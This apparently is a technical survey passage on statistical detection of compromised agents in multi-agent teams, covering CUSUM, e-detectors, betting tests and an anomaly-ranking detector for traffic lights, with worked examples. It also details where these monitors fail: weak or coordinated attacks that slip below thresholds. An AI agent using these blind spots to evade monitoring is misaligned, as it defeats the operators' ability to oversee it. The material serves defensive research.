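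Adding up the whole team's scores would make the attack easier to detect. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, then after 100 steps one agent's total is only 0.9 standard deviations below normal, while the team's total is 4.8 below. However, the team's total would not show which agent was compromised, and removing one agent would not stop an attacker who could switch to another.

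## Setting the alarm without examples of attacks (2025–2026)

A deployed team needs an alarm threshold before anyone has attacked it. Lischke and colleagues set their minimum probabilities by hand. A few hundred recordings of normal play give only a rough estimate of the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

A defender who knows exactly how a normal agent behaves can use a formula from statistical theory to turn an acceptable rate of false alarms into a threshold. Without that knowledge, the defender can assume that a certain number of agents are compromised and flag that many.

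### Delay against false alarms

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics to which CUSUM belongs. Observations follow a distribution $f_0$ until an unknown time and a different distribution $f_1$ afterwards. The defender chooses $\gamma$, the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms, and looks for the rule that detects the change fastest within that limit. If the observations are independent and false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is roughly

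$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}, \qquad D(f_1 \| f_0) = \sum_a f_1(a) \ln\frac{f_1(a)}{f_0(a)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence for the change that each step provides. The delay grows only logarithmically with the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. Suppose a teammate's five actions normally have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and an attacker makes it choose uniformly at random. The divergence is 0.87, so the delay is about 8 steps with one false alarm per 1,000 steps and about 16 steps with one per million. If the attacker randomises the action on only half of the steps, the divergence falls to 0.26 and the delays rise to about 27 and 54 steps.

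Dán describes the search for a compromised teammate as a problem of this kind and names two obstacles. The distribution $f_1$ depends on the attack, which the defender does not know, and both distributions change with the state of the environment.

### Games with a known equilibrium

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) removed the second obstacle by studying a game whose normal behaviour never changes. A mediator, such as a map service that suggests routes to drivers, repeatedly draws a combination of actions, one per player, from a known distribution $\pi$ and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow it.

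An attacker takes over the mediator at an unknown time and starts drawing from another distribution to lower one player's payoff. This player sees only its own payoffs, so its detector monitors those, whereas the detectors for teams monitor actions.

Kazari and colleagues proved that, for a given divergence from $\pi$, the most harmful attack makes each payoff $u$ less likely the higher it is:

$$\tau_\theta(u) \propto \pi(u)\, e^{-\theta u}.$$

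A larger $\theta$ does more harm and is easier to detect. For example, if payoffs of 0 and 10 are normally equally likely, an attack with $\theta = 0.1$ makes the payoff 0 about 73% of the time and lowers the player's average payoff from 5 to 2.7.

The defender first decides on $\epsilon$, the smallest average loss per step worth detecting, which determines the weakest attack to look for. The detector runs a CUSUM against this attack. It also checks the sums of the most recent payoffs over many window lengths, which catches stronger attacks sooner. Its threshold is

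$$\mu = \ln\big(3(D_{\min}+1)^2\big) - \ln\big(\alpha\,|\ln \alpha|\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac1\gamma,$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the divergence of the weakest attack. The defender can calculate this without a single recording of an attack. Kazari and colleagues proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no other rule has a substantially shorter worst-case delay against attacks of this form.

They tested the detector on an extended version of the game of Chicken, in which each of two players has three actions and earns 6.08 on average. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the payoffs give $D_{\min} \approx 0.018$. For one false alarm per 50,000 steps, the threshold is then about 9.6 and the theoretical delay about 600 steps. The simulated delay was around 500 steps, and it grew with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as the theory predicts.

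Kazari and colleagues suggest choosing $\epsilon$ based on the length of the game. In their example, the game lasts 500 rounds and the attacked player can tolerate a loss of 250, about 8% of its expected total. An attacker who causes a loss of less than 0.5 per round cannot exceed this limit, even if nobody notices. But the detector needs about 500 rounds to catch an attacker who causes a loss of exactly 0.5 per round, and by then the player has lost about 250. The detector therefore offers almost no protection against this attack and is useful only against stronger ones.

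The second test used a model of road traffic in Sioux Falls with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Each of 528 players sends goods between two points and chooses among the five shortest routes. There are $5^{528}$ combinations of routes, too many to calculate an exact equilibrium, so Kazari and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find an approximate one and sorted the attacked player's payoffs into 1,000 levels. Despite these approximations, the detector identified the attacks and limited the losses. This is encouraging for learned teams, because a defender can also know their normal behaviour only approximately.

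The guarantee covers only attacks of the form $\tau_\theta$, and Kazari and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the detector might do more harm with a different distribution. In their tests, the detector also caught attacks that used randomly chosen distributions outside this family, but a random distribution is a much weaker test than one designed to exploit the detector.

The guarantee also assumes that each step is independent of the last. In a team, one agent's move changes what everyone does next. Kazari and colleagues present their result as a first step towards handling this dependence.

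### Betting against normal behaviour

Tests that remain valid at any stopping time can handle behaviour that changes from step to step. They work like a gambler betting against the claim that everything is normal. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes it on bets that are fair if the claim is true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $b$ units is at most $1/b$. A gambler who stops on first reaching $b$ still has an average wealth of 1 or less, because the bets are fair, so this can happen in at most one game in $b$.

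An ordinary statistical test does not give this protection if an observer repeats it at every step, because its small error rates add up over an episode.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the betting method to games, starting with those that repeat the same situation. After each round, the monitor takes a player's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the payoff another action would have earned. It then multiplies the wealth by $1 - \lambda X$, where $X$ is the difference and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If another action would have earned 0.4 more and $\lambda = 0.5$, the wealth grows by 20%. In an equilibrium no other action earns more on average, so the wealth is not expected to grow.

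The monitor works without access to the players' strategies, but it requires the payoffs of actions that nobody took. A team of robots could get these payoffs only from a good model of its environment.

For games in which the situation changes, Gauthier and colleagues used a different bet. The monitor knows the policy $\pi_i$ that agent $i$ should follow and picks an alternative policy $\pi_i'$ that a deviating agent might follow. At each step it multiplies the wealth by

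$$E_t = \frac{\pi_i'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The bet is fair because, in every state, the average of this ratio under the correct policy is $\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_i'(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)} = 1$. With $n$ agents, a threshold of $n/\alpha$ keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most $\alpha$.

The experiment used a simple football game on a 5-by-4 grid, in which one player followed a fixed mixture of its equilibrium policy and a more timid one from the start. The time to detection grew with the inverse square of the deviation, as the theory predicts, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect.

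In a predator-prey game on a 10-by-10 grid, the monitor was not given the size of the predator's deviation from its expected policy. It averaged the wealth from bets on several possible deviations, which keeps the combined bet fair, and the time to detection followed the same inverse-square law. In both games, however, the monitor had the exact policy the agent should have followed, a requirement that Gauthier and colleagues list as a limitation.

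### A threshold for predicted actions

A teammate's predictor could stand in for the known policy. Gauthier and colleagues did not try this, so what follows is only a worked example. It uses the same five predicted probabilities as before, and the alternative is an even mixture of the prediction and random choice:

| Action | Predicted probability | Alternative probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
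| A | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.50 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.115 | 3.83 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5.50 |

The observer multiplies the ratios of the actions the teammate takes and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 100. If the predictions are right, this happens in at most 1% of normal episodes, whether they last 25 steps or 10,000. If the teammate takes action C at every step, the alarm goes off at the sixth step, when the product rises from $2.5^5 \approx 98$ to $2.5^6 \approx 244$. A teammate acting at random would set it off after about seven steps on average.

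If any one of nine observers can raise the alarm, the threshold rises to 900 to keep the total false positive rate at or below 1%. Seven actions in a row with a predicted probability of 0.05 give a product of about 610 and eight give about 1,526, so the alarm comes after eight such actions, two more than with one observer. If ten agents all watch one another, there are 90 pairs and the threshold is 9,000, which takes ten such actions. In both cases, the 1% limit holds even if the observers tend to make the same mistakes.

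The method could also catch a teammate that is too predictable, which the 2023 detector cannot do. The observer would keep a second product, using an alternative that raises the probability of action A to 0.85 and halves the others. It would raise the alarm when the average of the two products exceeds 100. A teammate that always took action A would trigger the alarm after 28 steps, and one that always took action C would still trigger it after six.

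All of this requires the predictions to be correct given everything the observer has seen so far, including the teammate's past actions. Suppose a delivery robot picks one of two routes at the start of each episode, the right-hand one 80% of the time, and then moves in that direction at every step. A predictor that ignores the robot's earlier moves gives "right" a probability of 0.8 at every step, which is accurate on average over many episodes. But in an episode with the left-hand route, every move multiplies the product by $0.35/0.2 = 1.75$, and the alarm goes off after nine steps. About 20% of normal episodes would therefore end in a false alarm. A predictor that took past moves into account would expect "left" after the first move left.

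Very small predicted probabilities can also cause false alarms. If the predictor gives an action a probability of 0.001 and the alternative gives it about 0.1, taking the action once multiplies the product by just over 100, enough to raise the alarm immediately. If the action's true probability is 0.01, a normal teammate would take it at least once in 22% of 25-step episodes. Neural networks can easily make errors this large on rare actions because the training data contain few examples of them.

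A defender can test the condition on normal play that the predictor has not trained on. If the predictions are right, at most about 1% of these episodes should cross the threshold. Ten or more false alarms in 400 episodes would be strong evidence that the predictions are wrong, because correct predictions would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

### Attacks that start late

A single product responds slowly to an attack that begins partway through an episode. With the probabilities in the table, a normal teammate shrinks the product by about 17% in a typical step. After 50 normal steps, the product would typically be around 0.00008, and an attack would first have to raise it back to its starting value. Gauthier and colleagues designed their test for deviations that are present from the start.

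Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solved this problem by starting a new product at every step and adding up all of them. The observer does not need to store each one, because the sum follows a simple rule:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,E_t, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

In normal play, the average of $M_t$ rises by 1 per step. The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches the threshold, so the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least the threshold. By the same reasoning, the probability of a false alarm in an episode of $m$ steps is at most $m$ divided by the threshold. For episodes of 150 steps, a threshold of 15,000 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%.

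The table shows how many actions of type C it takes to set off the alarm. Both methods have a false positive rate of at most 1% in a 150-step episode:

| Normal steps before the attack | Single product, threshold 100 | Restarted products, threshold 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 50 | about 16 | at most 10 |
| 100 | about 26 | at most 10 |

Shin and colleagues' method does not require independent observations or a precise model of normal behaviour. They demonstrated it on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that the team had normally lost by at least one point on average and that no game was decided by more than 80 points. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

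This flexibility could help with learned predictors, whose probabilities are never exactly right. A defender could define normal behaviour as an average score above some value, instead of relying on every predicted probability. The detector would react more slowly, because each unusual action is weaker evidence under a looser definition of normal.

### Assuming how many agents are compromised

Murimi's detector for traffic lights, BARD-MARL, avoids the threshold by ranking the agents and flagging a fixed number of them. It works on a recording of a whole run:

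1. It sorts the observations of all agents into eight groups of similar situations.
2. For each agent, it records which action follows which situation and how the agent moves between these combinations. It adds simple statistics, such as the agent's average reward and the share of its most common action.
3. It measures how strongly the trained communication system uses the links between the agent and its neighbours.
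4. An algorithm called Isolation Forest splits the agents into groups at random, again and again. An agent that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high suspicion score.
5. It flags the most suspicious agents, as many as the operator assumes are compromised.

Murimi tested versions that use only the behavioural features and versions that add the communication statistics. The best-known results come from runs with 10% of the agents compromised, but Murimi also reports averages over runs with 10%, 20% and 30%:

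| Agents | Attack | Evidence used | AUC, 10% compromised | Average AUC, 10–30% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Inverted queue readings | Behaviour and communication | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| 25 | Several lights forced into the same phase | Behaviour only | 0.917 | 0.602 |
| 100 | One fixed phase per compromised light | Behaviour and communication | 0.982 | 0.905 |
| 100 | Several lights forced into the same phase | Behaviour and communication | 0.982 | 0.889 |

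For the coordinated attack on 25 agents, an average AUC of 0.602 means that the AUC at 20% and 30% was about 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the method looks for agents that differ from the rest, and a large group of attackers acting alike does not stand out. On the larger grid, a simple check for unusual observations detected inverted queue readings better than BARD-MARL did, with an average AUC of 0.628 against 0.571.

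In these tests, Murimi gave the detector the true share of compromised agents, so it flagged the right number. Against the coordinated attack on 100 traffic lights, the F1 score was 0.78, so about eight of the ten flagged lights were compromised. If an operator assumed 20 compromised lights when there were ten, at least half of the flags would be wrong. The detector would flag ten working lights if the operator assumed ten were compromised and none were.

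Wrong flags can do harm if the team acts on them. Murimi tried cutting the communication links of flagged traffic lights, but the results did not meet the success criteria set in advance. In one test with random sensor noise, cutting the links made traffic significantly worse.

Murimi notes that an operator could set a threshold on the suspicion scores instead, but leaves the choice of its value to future work. This choice is difficult because the scores measure how unusual an agent is compared with the others in the same run, and some agent is always the most unusual, even when there is no attack.
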